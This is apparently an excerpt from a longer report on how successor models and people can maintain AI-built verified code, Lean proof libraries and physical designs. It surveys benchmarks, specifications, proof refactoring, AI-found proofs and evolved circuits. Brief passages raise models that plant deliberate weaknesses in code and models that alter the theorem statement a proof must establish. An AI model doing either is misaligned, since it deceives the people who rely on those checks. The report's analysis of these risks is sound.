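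VeriContest, a benchmark from May 2026, has about a thousand programming-contest problems in Rust with specifications that experts have reviewed. Given the code and the specification, GPT-5.5 produced a valid proof on its first attempt in 14% of cases. By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues had translated the programs and specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all of them (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

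They work for the company that makes the translation tool, and their agents could run Lean any number of times, so the two results are not directly comparable. But when they used the benchmark's own method on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, Opus 5.5 failed on only one.

One of the problems is to reverse the digits of a number. The program repeatedly removes the number's last digit and adds it to the end of the result. For 123, the number and the result go from 123 and 0 to 12 and 3, then 1 and 32, then 0 and 321. To prove that this always works, Opus had to find a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. Its invariant was essentially that continuing from the current pair always leads to the right answer. A successor can also learn from the invariant why the loop works. Unlike a comment, it can't go out of date unnoticed, because Lean checks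 it.

Serbanuta and colleagues also tried several models on a sample of ten theorems, running each model once per theorem at each effort setting. The table shows how many theorems each of five models proved.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
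| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Haiku 4.5 attempted only eight or nine of the theorems at each setting. It would be useless as a successor here, while Haiku 5.5, still a small and cheap model, does almost as well as Opus. On the full set, Luna at extra high effort proved 1,146 of the 1,325 theorems and left 179 for Opus. Without Opus, a team relying on Luna would be stuck on about one theorem in seven, at least at first. Haiku 5.5 might prove many of those, since at its two highest settings it proved all ten of the most expensive theorems in that run.

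Models wrote all these proofs from scratch, for small, finished programs. A maintainer more often has to repair one proof among thousands that depend on each other. The closest results come from benchmarks based on large verified projects. A system described in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4. The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that Dafny benchmarks mostly test local repairs, and uses a separate benchmark, Dalek Bench, for completing and repairing Lean proofs inside an existing repository. Neither the seL4 benchmark nor Dalek Bench tests whether a model can take a change request for a verified program and update the code, specification and proof together, as a successor would have to.

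### Writing the specification

Models are less reliable at writing specifications than at proving that code meets them. In the original VeriContest results, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92% of the problems but a correct specification for only 48%. Serbanuta and colleagues didn't retest specification writing, because they started from the experts' specifications.

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured how specifications affect performance on real maintenance tasks. They wrote formal specifications for the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, using the developers' fixes as a guide, and tested each specification with automated checks and language models looking for counterexamples. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the issues without a specification and 95.1% with the correct one. When it had to write its own specification first, it did no better than without one.

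Only 56% of the specifications Opus wrote passed an audit. Most of those that failed covered just part of the required behavior, like the contract that let the rent payment vanish. Ma and colleagues also report that 92% of the specifications from unresolved issues failed the audit, compared with 51% of those from resolved ones. Both rates are higher than the overall failure rate of 44%, so the figures can't all describe the same set of specifications, but they suggest that better specifications go with better fixes.

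One issue in the plotting library Matplotlib shows how much a single clause in a specification can matter. The library cut off parts of some histograms because it calculated the plot's edges from a simplified set of points. A specification that only required the plotting area to contain every point would still allow an area that was far too large. The specification in the benchmark also requires each edge to touch at least one point, which leaves only one possible answer.

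To keep the proof manageable, Ma and colleagues summarized each existing function that a fix calls in an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, instead of verifying the function. In the Matplotlib example, the axiom states that one mode of a function returns all the points in their original order. They tested such axioms against the real functions, but if a successor later changes a function, its axiom may become false and the proof will still pass. The proof also covers a Lean version of the fix, while users run a Python version, and only tests and reviews check that the two match. A successor therefore needs a list of the axioms and has to retest each one whenever the function it describes changes.

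Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both have stronger successors, and since proof scores rose quickly, specification scores may have risen too. Specifications are harder to improve by trial and error, however, because verification still succeeds when a specification is incomplete, so the model doesn't get the error message that a bad proof would produce.

### Whether a specification can replace understanding

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) makes an economic case for verified AI-written code. Proving seL4 correct took about half a person-day per line of code, so for most software the bugs cost less than a proof would. Language models reduce the cost of proofs, and it doesn't matter if they make things up, because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs. Kleppmann expects people to eventually stop reading AI-written code, as they stopped reading the machine code that compilers produce. If he is right,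 handovers become much less trouble, because nobody needs to understand code that a machine can replace and recheck.

The cost has fallen since he wrote that, as the $1.20 proofs show, and AI is starting to verify larger programs too. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote and verified security software, including an implementation of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic. De Moura's main example is zlib, a widely used compression library. Claude rewrote it in Lean with little human guidance and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data up to a gigabyte returns the original.

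That theorem is valuable, but it doesn't require the library to make data smaller. The zlib format allows a program to store data uncompressed, so a successor could ruin the compression and the proof would still pass. Spiwack says his specifications described the results of his functions but not how the functions computed them, so he still had to read the code carefully to make sure it wasn't slow. Verified software still needs ordinary tests, which can measure both compression and speed.

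Specifications can also be hard to read. Spiwack has a doctorate in this field, and the main invariant of his small solver took him about 50 lines. He forgot parts of it and noticed only when the agent failed to prove something. The proofs grew to more than 7,000 lines, and he lost track of them completely. When a proof took a long time, he couldn't tell whether the agent was lost or the proof was badly designed. Although he had specified the verified program himself, he would have struggled to maintain its proofs without a strong model.

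De Moura's partial answer is to write the specification as a simple, slow program that is obviously correct, then prove that the fast version always gives the same result. For example, a slow route planner could try every route and pick the shortest. A maintainer who couldn't follow the fast planner's algorithm could still read the slow one and change it when the requirements change. This works well for calculations, but less well for parts of a program where nobody can write a simple correct version, such as a screen layout.

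*From Reading Code to Reading Spec* (2026) proposes a less formal version, in which maintainers read and edit a structured description of the codebase instead of the code. To check the description, a model rebuilds the code from it, and the project's existing tests are used to compare the rebuilt code with the original. The check is only as good as those tests, so it would have the same gaps that let so many flawed patches through.

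The most serious problem for a handover is that the builder may have written the specification as well as the code. If it misunderstood what the bank wanted, it will make the same mistake in both, and the proof will show only that they agree. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) tested this arrangement on 400 problems in four programming languages and found that a program can pass verification against the model's own specification without covering the requirements.

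De Moura argues that a specification is the best defense against a model that plants deliberate weaknesses, because it defines correct behavior independently of the model that wrote the code. That is true only if someone other than that model wrote or checked the specification. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a tutorial for the verification language F*, warns that agents can produce far more than people can review, and that someone still has to check that the proven statements match what the users intended.

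A formal specification does shorten that review, since six lines of contract are easier to check than the code behind them. Reviewers can also test a specification by giving the verifier obviously wrong programs. Ma and colleagues did this by making small errors in correct code and checking that verification failed. For the bank, the reviewer could submit a transfer function that never moves money. Dafny would accept it under the first contract, and the reviewer would know within seconds that a rule was missing. Even a weak successor can run such checks, but it's better to run them while the builder is still available to strengthen the contract and redo the proof.

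## Keeping machine-checked proofs readable and up to date

A proof about a program has to change when the program does. A machine-checked proof of a mathematical theorem also needs maintenance, because the proof is itself a program. It runs in a particular version of Lean and calls lemmas (smaller results already proved) from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. When Lean or Mathlib changes, the proof can stop working even though the mathematics is still correct. Other people may also want to use part of the proof, and they first have to find and understand that part.

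### How a correct proof stops working

Lean and Mathlib change almost every week. Their developers rename lemmas and reorganize files, and a proof that still uses an old name fails. In *Lean Refactor*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) took 194 AI-written proofs of competition problems that worked in Lean 4.19 and rechecked them in later versions. All 194 worked in 4.20.1 and 187 in 4.22, but only 141 worked in 4.26 and 140 (72%) in 4.29.

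Those proofs were self-contained. Lu and colleagues couldn't run the same test on research projects, because changing versions breaks the connections within such a project, however good its proofs are. Most projects therefore record one exact version of Lean and of Mathlib and stay with it. Their proofs keep working as long as somebody can run the old version, but they can't use newer work. A project can't normally import results from another project that uses a different version of Mathlib. In a discussion that Lu and colleagues cite, one Lean user wrote, "It needs to be the exact same version." The six libraries that *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compared with Mathlib in November 2026 relied on five different versions of it.

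As a stopgap, a team that needs only the final theorem can state it as an axiom in the newer version, keep the old files as evidence and start building on the theorem at once. But if a definition has changed between the versions, the axiom may no longer match what the old proof established.

Version changes also affect the successor model. A model learns lemma names in training and keeps suggesting them after Mathlib has dropped them. A team may choose an open-weight model because nobody can switch it off, but that model's knowledge of Mathlib gets a little more out of date every week.

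### A fact buried inside a proof

Lean accepts a badly organized proof as readily as a good one. This proof shows that if you multiply a whole number by the next one and add 1, the result is odd:

```lean
theorem product_plus_one_odd (n : Nat) : (n * (n + 1) + 1) % 2 = 1 := by
  have even_product : n * (n + 1) % 2 = 0 := by
    rcases Nat.mod_two_eq_zero_or_one n with h | h <;>
      simp [Nat.mul_mod, Nat.add_mod, h]
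  omega
```

The `have` step proves that n × (n + 1) is even by checking the cases where n is even and where n is odd. The `omega` step then proves that adding 1 gives an odd number.

Someone who later wants to prove that n × (n + 1) / 2 is always a whole number needs the same fact. But `even_product` exists only inside this proof, so they have to copy it or prove it again. It would be more useful as a separate theorem:

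```lean
theorem even_product (n : Nat) : n * (n + 1) % 2 = 0 := by
  rcases Nat.mod_two_eq_zero_or_one n with h | h <;>
    simp [Nat.mul_mod, Nat.add_mod, h]

theorem product_plus_one_odd (n : Nat) : (n * (n + 1) + 1) % 2 = 1 := by
  have h := even_product n
  omega
```

This also makes upgrades easier. Suppose five proofs need the same argument, and a later version of Lean no longer accepts the name `Nat.mod_two_eq_zero_or_one`, which the argument uses. If all five use the separate theorem, the maintainer has to repair only that theorem's proof instead of five copies of the argument.

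### How AI-written libraries differ from Mathlib

AI systems now write Lean libraries with millions of lines, and they bury facts in this way more often than people do. Asher and Pellegrino compared four AI-generated libraries with Mathlib and two other human-written ones. They count a library as human-written if people review every contribution, even if AI drafted some of it. People review little or none of the AI-generated libraries line by line.

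| Library | Written by | Lines | Inline claims per theorem | Text used once | Instances | Private | Three or more explicit arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | people | 2.4 million | 0.21 | 31% | 10.7% | 1.1% | 23% |
| CSLib | people | 49,000 | 0.31 | 36% | 6.2% | 4.1% | 24% |
| PhysLib | people | 207,000 | 0.64 | 43% | 5.4% | 3.4% | 31% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 713,000 | 0.81 | 37% | 2.7% | 17.2% | 54% |
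| Tau Ceti | AI | 6.5 million | 0.89 | 42% | 3.2% | 14.0% | 44% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1.8 million | 1.61 | 51% | 0.8% | 18.7% | 44% |
| Atlas | AI | 1.8 million | 3.22 | 61% | 1.2% | 37.1% | 47% |

An inline claim is a `have` or `suffices` step inside a proof. The AI-generated libraries have 0.81 to 3.22 inline claims per theorem, compared with 0.21 to 0.64 in the human-written ones. In Atlas, nearly one theorem in five has at least five, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in Mathlib. The measure is crude because it counts every `have` equally, including the one left in the improved example above, which only looks up the new theorem.

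"Text used once" is the share of a library's text that belongs to theorems and definitions used by exactly one other theorem or definition. It is more than half in Atlas and CSLib Frontier. Those libraries contain many separate lemmas, but the lemmas often form chains in which each is used only to prove the next. So splitting a long proof into lemmas isn't enough, because the lemmas also have to be facts that other proofs need.

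The remaining columns describe how easily other code can use a result. Only the file that contains a private theorem can use it. AI systems marked 14% to 37% of their theorems and definitions private, compared with about 1% to 4% in the human-written libraries. Maintainers can change a private theorem without breaking other files, and a successor can easily delete the word "private". But authors working in other files may not know the theorem exists, and may prove it again.

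An instance records that a structure belongs to a general type, for example that the integers form a ring (a system with addition and multiplication that follow certain rules). Lean can then apply every theorem about rings to the integers automatically. With fewer instances, the next author has to make more of these connections by hand. Explicit arguments also add work because they are inputs that anyone using a theorem has to write out, like the `n` in `even_product n`. Mathlib contributors leave an argument implicit if Lean can infer it from the others.

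AI authorship may not explain all these differences. Mathlib's contributors keep an archive of one-off proofs outside the main library, and those proofs have 0.89 inline claims per theorem, the same as Tau Ceti. People also seem to state facts inside a proof when they write it for a single purpose. But the archive's design choices resemble those of the human-written libraries. Only 3.3% of its theorems and definitions are private, 6.4% are instances, and 19% of its theorems have many explicit arguments. Asher and Pellegrino conclude that purpose may explain part of the difference in proof structure but not the difference in design choices.

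The libraries' age and subject may also matter. People have reorganized Mathlib for years, while the AI-generated libraries are new. Subject areas within Mathlib differ by a factor of 17 in inline claims. CSLib and CSLib Frontier cover the same subject, but the AI-generated one still has about five times as many inline claims per theorem and a much larger share of private results. Nobody has yet tested whether these features make a library harder for a successor to extend.

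### Shortening proofs and moving them to new versions

A weak successor model can rewrite proofs more safely than ordinary code, because Lean rejects any rewrite that no longer proves the theorem. Lu and colleagues' system, Lean Refactor, uses this check. They collected over 200,000 pairs of long and short proofs of the same theorems and had a language model extract 9,237 strategies from them, such as replacing a long induction with a single library lemma. Each strategy includes instructions, an example and a description of when it applies, along with how much checking time it saves and which Lean versions it works in.

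Given a long proof, the system looks up strategies that suit the proof's parts. A language model plans the changes and makes them one at a time, and Lean checks each new version. If a change fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. If it keeps failing, the system skips that change.

Lean Refactor with Gemini 3 Flash shortened proofs from two collections of competition problems by an average of 88% and 70%. Human-written proofs from four research projects had less to cut and shrank by 20% to 34%. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, Lean Refactor shortened the proofs in PutnamBench, the harder of the two competition collections, by 51%. On the same budget, the best version of Claude Code with Haiku shortened them by 35%.

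Even GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model whose training ended before any of the tested Lean versions were released, shortened PutnamBench proofs by about 30%. The strategies helped only a little. Without them, the model shortened proofs by 27% to 29%, and did slightly better on one of the three Lean versions. The weak model was usable mostly because Lean checks its rewrites, so a bad one wastes some time but never enters the library. As with contracts, the team still has to keep the model from changing the statement being proved.

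Shorter proofs sometimes keep working longer. In the test of 194 proofs, 166 of the shortened versions still worked in Lean 4.29, against 140 of the originals. On PutnamBench, however, more of the originals than the shortened versions still worked. Lu and colleagues attribute the different results to differences between the collections. A shorter proof has fewer steps that can break, but if it relies on one powerful automatic step, a change to that step breaks the whole proof.

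Shorter proofs can also take longer to check. When the system optimized only for length on the easier competition problems, checking time roughly doubled on average, because a few proofs became many times slower. When it favored strategies known to save time, checking time fell by 30%. Maintainers have to recheck the whole library after every upgrade, so they should measure checking time as well as length. They should also test a sample of rewritten proofs in a newer version before discarding the originals.

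### Choosing lemmas that others can use

A proof can be short and still keep its useful facts to itself. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Refactor*, built a system that tries to turn those facts into general lemmas. It works in four stages:

1. It selects fragments of the proof and copies each into a separate theorem.
2. It designs more general lemmas based on those fragments.
3. It proves the new lemmas.
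4. It rewrites the original proof to use them and deletes the copied fragments.

The second stage matters most, as a problem from the 1968 Putnam mathematics competition shows. The task is to prove that for any list K₀, K₁, K₂, … of compact sets of rational numbers, some compact set of rationals doesn't fit inside any set on the list. (Roughly, a set is compact if the points of any infinite sequence in it crowd around at least one point of the set.) For each n, the proof picks a rational number that is outside Kₙ but within 1/(n + 1) of zero. These numbers approach zero, so together with zero they form a compact set. That set doesn't fit inside any Kₙ, because each Kₙ lacks the number picked for it.

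An AI-written proof of this took 86 lines, many of them spent showing that this particular set is compact. Claude Code, using a standard set of refactoring instructions, moved that argument into a separate lemma. But the lemma covered only rational numbers that approach zero at exactly this rate, and hardly anyone will need that again. Proof-Refactor produced two broader lemmas. One states that every nonempty open set of rationals contains a point outside any given compact set. The other states that, in any space where distances are defined, a sequence converges to a point if its nth term is always within 1/(n + 1) of that point. Mathlib already had a theorem that derives compactness from this convergence, and the whole proof shrank to 52 lines.

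On 96 competition proofs, a language model judge gave Proof-Refactor an average score of 4.19 and Claude Code 3.75. The largest gain was in the clarity and generality of the lemma statements. On 28 problems, the judge agreed with human reviewers 75% of the time about which system's version was better. In a further test, Proof-Refactor's average improvement was 0.31 points, but it lost on 52% of problems and won on only 39%. Its wins must therefore have been larger on average than its losses. Because losses were so common, a maintainer should compare each new proof with the old one before accepting it.

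Designing lemmas seems to need a stronger model than shortening proofs. Proof-Refactor ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and consulted Gemini 3.1 Pro about which fragments to extract and how to generalize them. Without Gemini's advice, the average improvement of 0.31 turned into a loss of 0.55. Fu and colleagues think that Opus had too much to keep track of when it designed lemmas and dealt with Lean's error messages in the same session. Nobody has tried the method with a weak model, and Lean would help such a model less with designing lemmas than with shortening proofs, because it rejects false lemmas but not true ones that nobody will ever use. The builder should therefore do this work before the handover. Starting early is also better because Fu and colleagues tested only single files, and reorganizing a large library is likely to be harder.

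### Letting a model review the proofs

Mathlib's human reviewers catch useless lemmas and duplicates, but they can't read libraries of several million lines. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) tested whether language models could help. A model that can search the library scores each proof from 1 to 10 on its use of existing results, use of automation, structure, quality of statement and adherence to Mathlib's conventions. It should find fault even with the improved example above, since Mathlib already proves that n × (n + 1) is even, in `Nat.even_mul_succ_self`.

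Caldwell used 218 pairs of proofs from contributions to Mathlib. Each pair consisted of an early version that reviewers had sent back and the version they finally accepted. Six models scored each version separately, with no indication that another existed. Random choice would favor the accepted version in 50% of pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 gave it a higher score in 80.8%, at $1.39 per pair. The figures were 70.2% and $0.14 for muse-glimmer-30b, an open-weight model, and 63.5% and $0.03 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, the weakest of the six.

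In one pair, the early version took several steps to prove a fact already in Mathlib, and the accepted version replaced them with a single line. All six models detected this every time. But when Caldwell reran the same model on the same proofs, between a fifth and almost half of its verdicts changed. Sonnet 5 may have had an advantage, because Caldwell had used it to choose the pairs. A successor could use a cheap model to decide which parts of a library to look at first, but should average several scores and leave any decision to delete or rewrite a proof to someone who has read it.

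### Certificates and explanations

A formal proof lets people know that a theorem is true without understanding why. To use the method on another problem, they need an explanation, which could describe the main idea, the steps that implement it and what would go wrong without them.

AI has made it much easier to get a machine-checked proof than an explanation of why the theorem is true. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the November 2026 proof of the hypothesis came as 17.4 million lines of Lean. That is more than seven times the size of Mathlib. At 1,000 lines a day, a person would need almost 48 years to read it.

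A written paper doesn't always make a proof understandable. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some of them with Lean certificates. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), it appeared the next day that almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by anyone. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, found the paper so badly written that "it's impossible to read it without AI help." To find out what one component of the proof guaranteed, she asked OpenAI's model Astra, which pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper. A reader without a capable model would have had to find and combine those claims by hand.

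### Explaining the Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant describes how the map stretches space near each point. If it is never zero, the map sends any two points that are close enough together to different results. The conjecture was that the map then sends any two points to different results, however far apart they are, and that another polynomial map can undo it.

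In July 2026, Claude Fable helped find a map of three numbers, x, y and z, for which this fails:

```
first result:   (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
second result:  y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
third result:   2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, for example, the third coordinate of the result is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced the map on July 20. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it in the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Their entry is dated the same day, and a check in Lean also appeared that day.

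The certificate was therefore available immediately, but it did not show where the formulas came from. A day later, Tao (2026) wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the map looked "like a massive miracle." The determinant of a map this complicated could have more than a thousand terms that depend on x, y and z, but here they all cancel.

Other mathematicians had already explained the map in geometric terms, and Terence Tao worked out a more elementary explanation for his blog, What's new. He starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), for instance, comes from three different pairs, because the linear factor can be t − 1, t − 2 or t − 3. This is why Fable's map sends three points to the same result.

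However, you can tell which pair produced the cubic if you already know roughly what the pair was. Suppose the linear factor was t − 1 and a small change to the pair moves the cubic's roots to 1.01, 2 and 2.98. The root 1.01 must still belong to the linear factor. Two different pairs that are very close together therefore never give the same cubic, provided that the linear factor's root differs from the quadratic's roots and the scale of the factors is fixed. The scale matters because doubling the linear factor and halving the quadratic gives the same cubic. Tao uses an equation that fixes the scale and also keeps the roots apart.

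This gives a map with the right behavior, but its inputs form a curved four-dimensional space, whereas the conjecture concerns ordinary space. Tao then keeps only the cubics that satisfy one more linear condition, which reduces the dimensions to three. There are essentially three types of condition. With one of them, a polynomial change of variables turns the curved space into ordinary three-dimensional space, and the result is Fable's map in slightly different coordinates. Tao verifies this by calculation but writes that he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for why that type works.

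Tao's account suggests further work that the formulas alone do not, though it doesn't make the counterexample any more certain. Mathematicians can, for example, try the same construction with polynomials of higher degree, or look for a reason why it can't work in two dimensions, where the conjecture was still open when Tao wrote. The account also shows exactly which part remains unexplained. Tao discussed the problem with an AI chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations, so the explanation came partly from working with a model.

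### Explaining the Aaronson-Ambainis proof

The Jacobian counterexample fits in three lines, but the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is a long chain of arguments. The conjecture implies a limit on quantum computers. When a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question about a string of bits, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in those bits. The fewer times it reads the string, the simpler the polynomial. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if such a polynomial varies enough, at least one bit substantially influences it.

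A bit's influence is the squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃. Flipping x₄ always changes this polynomial by 0.5, so the influence of x₄ is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is only 0.01. If there is always an influential bit, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one. It reads the most influential bit, works out the polynomial that remains, and repeats until the unread bits hardly matter. So on most inputs, the quantum computer can't use exponentially fewer reads than the ordinary one.

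Physical Superintelligence (PSI) is a startup whose research system ran a non-public Anthropic model. On the third day of its run, the system had a complete proof, which Lean accepted. PSI shared the proof with Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had proved a special case of the conjecture's prediction in August. PSI announced the result on November 6, 2026, and the explanation these four wrote is dated the next day.

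*Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) divides its argument into four main steps, most of them with a name and a statement that readers can use separately. This is much like turning a fact inside a long proof into a named lemma. The paper also relates each step to earlier research, for example by comparing one with a conjecture by Lovett and Zhang and another with a lemma by Reimer, so that specialists can see which parts are new and which of their own methods might apply.

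They also made the theorem weaker on purpose. PSI's proof shows that some bit has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶, where d is the degree of the polynomial. The explanation doesn't aim for the best possible exponent, because the main ideas are clearer without the extra work. Mathematicians can cite the Lean proof if they need the strongest bound, or start with the explanation if they want to adapt the method.

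Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he believed the proof although he hadn't yet understood it. He said he believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because human experts had gone through it and understood it.

This case is encouraging for successors. Blanc and colleagues used Anthropic's public models to help them understand the proof and prepare the explanation, while the model that found the proof was not available to the public. But they had worked on the same problem only months before and had early access to the proof. Few of the results that OpenAI released in October will have readers so well prepared, and a mathematician who studies one of them in ten years may have only the certificate and a badly written paper.

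## Maintaining hardware and other physical designs

A successor who changes a proof or a program can often find out within minutes whether it still passes its checks, but a changed machine part or chip must first be made, and making and testing it can take weeks or months. Simulations are faster, but they are only as accurate as their assumptions about the materials and surroundings. Heat or a new supplier's metal can change how a part behaves even if the design stays the same. Design files can also describe a part's shape exactly without explaining why it has that shape.

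### Changing one dimension

Suppose a builder designed an aluminum holder for the steel bearing in which a fan's shaft turns. The holder is a ring around the bearing, with a flange that screws onto the fan's frame. In a CAD (computer-aided design) program, the dimensions can depend on each other like cells in a spreadsheet. Here are the main ones, in millimeters:

```
bearing      = 22                    # outside diameter of the bearing
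wall         = 4                     # thickness of the ring
ring         = bearing + 2 * wall    # outside diameter: 30
screw_circle = ring + 2 * 1 + 6      # 38
```

The screws sit on a circle around the ring. The last formula leaves a 1 mm gap between the ring and the screw heads, which are 6 mm wide.

A successor wants to fit a thicker shaft, which needs a 26 mm bearing. They change the first number, and the program redraws the holder with a 34 mm ring, a 42 mm screw circle and the same 4 mm wall.

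Now suppose the successor has only an exported shape, such as an STL file, which stores the surface as a mesh of triangles. The hole is a band of small flat faces, and its size isn't linked to the ring's outer diameter. The successor can still widen the hole to 26 mm, but the outer diameter stays at 30 mm, so the wall shrinks to (30 − 26) / 2 = 2 mm. The file looks fine, and a workshop could make the part without noticing the thin wall.

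The CAD model can mislead the successor too. The redrawn holder doesn't fit the fan because the builder used a formula for the diameter of the screw circle, which should have been fixed at 38 mm to match the threaded holes already in the fan's frame. Design intent is the engineering term for how a model should respond to changes, and the formulas capture it only for the changes the designer anticipated. If the successor moves the screws back to 38 mm, there is room only for a 30 mm ring and a 2 mm wall. Whether that wall is thick enough depends on why the builder chose 4 mm, and neither file gives the reason.

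### Thompson's evolved circuit

Unlike the bearing holder, a circuit that Adrian Thompson produced at the University of Sussex in the 1990s had parts with no recognizable job. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how he used a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly varies and selects candidate designs, to configure a real FPGA. An FPGA is a chip with logic cells that software can rewire.

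The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use only 100 cells in one corner of the chip, with no clock and no outside components. Many people thought the task was impossible because each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the tones lasts about 100,000 times as long.

A string of 1,800 bits specified the wiring and function of all 100 cells. The algorithm started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played five bursts of each tone and scored the string on the difference in average output voltage between the tones. The next generation consisted of the best string and 49 new ones, made by combining and randomly altering strings that had scored well. Each evaluation took five seconds, and the whole run took two to three weeks. After about 4,100 generations, Thompson could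 see no more errors in the output.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. Only about half of the cells and wires had any path to the output. He fixed the outputs of as many cells as he could at constant values without harming the circuit's performance. This left 32 cells that the circuit needed, some of which had no path to the output. Two signals passed through one such cell, but its own output wasn't connected to anything, and fixing that output still severely damaged performance. Thompson suspected that such cells influenced their neighbors through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears in a circuit diagram.

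A maintainer who tidied up this design would probably delete the unconnected cells first, and tests might not catch the damage right away. In one corner of the circuit, holding a single cell at a constant value did so little harm that Thompson's automatic test missed it, but doing the same to several cells together had a noticeable effect. He had to watch an oscilloscope for minutes at a time to see the rare errors.

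The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C that it had been exposed to during the search. When Thompson put a 60-watt light bulb near the chip and heated its case to 43.0 °C, the output for the 10 kHz tone sometimes dropped briefly to 0 volts. When he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening and the case cooled to 23.5 °C, the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts.

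Thompson also loaded the final 50 strings into a different region of the same chip. The score of the best circuit fell by about 7%, but another of the 50 came within 0.1% of a perfect score there. After 100 more generations, performance was perfect again. That takes about seven hours at five seconds per evaluation. He wondered whether the circuit would work on another chip of the same type, but he didn't try one in this experiment.

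Thompson could adapt the circuit without understanding it, but he needed the test equipment, the search program and the other 49 strings. A successor with only the best string would have the complete design but little to repair it with.

Thompson explained that the circuit was so hard to follow because the genetic algorithm, unlike human engineers, didn't have to divide it into parts and restrict how the parts could affect each other. Engineers couldn't design a system without those restrictions, but working without them probably helped the algorithm solve the task with so few cells. The restrictions also let a maintainer change one part of an ordinary circuit without having to reconsider the rest.

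### Wireless chips designed by deep learning

At very high radio frequencies, the shape of the metal on a chip determines what the metal does, such as filter a signal, split it or work as an antenna. Emir Ali Karahan, Zheng Liu, Aggraj Gupta and colleagues at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras used AI to choose these shapes, according to *Researchers used deep learning and an evolutionary algorithm to design chips*. A neural network predicted how each shape would behave, and an evolutionary algorithm varied the shapes and tested the results.

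The network mainly predicts S-parameters, which describe how much of a signal entering at one connection bounces back or comes out at another. Such networks can be orders of magnitude faster than a full simulation, according to *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (2026), so an algorithm can practically try many shapes.

A team led by Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton manufactured a handful of AI-generated chip designs and found that they worked. Many were more efficient than existing chips, according to The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. The structures look random, and Sengupta said, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

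An engineer can adjust a conventional design by hand. For example, a simple filter may block one frequency with a side strip a quarter of a wavelength long. If signals travel along the chip at half the speed of light, the strip must be 0.625 mm long to block 60 GHz. To block 50 GHz instead, the engineer lengthens it to 0.75 mm. A random-looking pattern may have no single length that sets the frequency, so the successor would have to run the search again with a new target.

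That is easy as long as the search still works, since the search takes only minutes. The successor needs the trained network, the search program, the original targets and data on the factory's materials. If the factory changes its materials, the network's predictions may be wrong until somebody retrains it. A company that uses such designs should therefore keep the whole design system. This is easier than keeping access to a commercial language model, because the company can store the specialized program itself.

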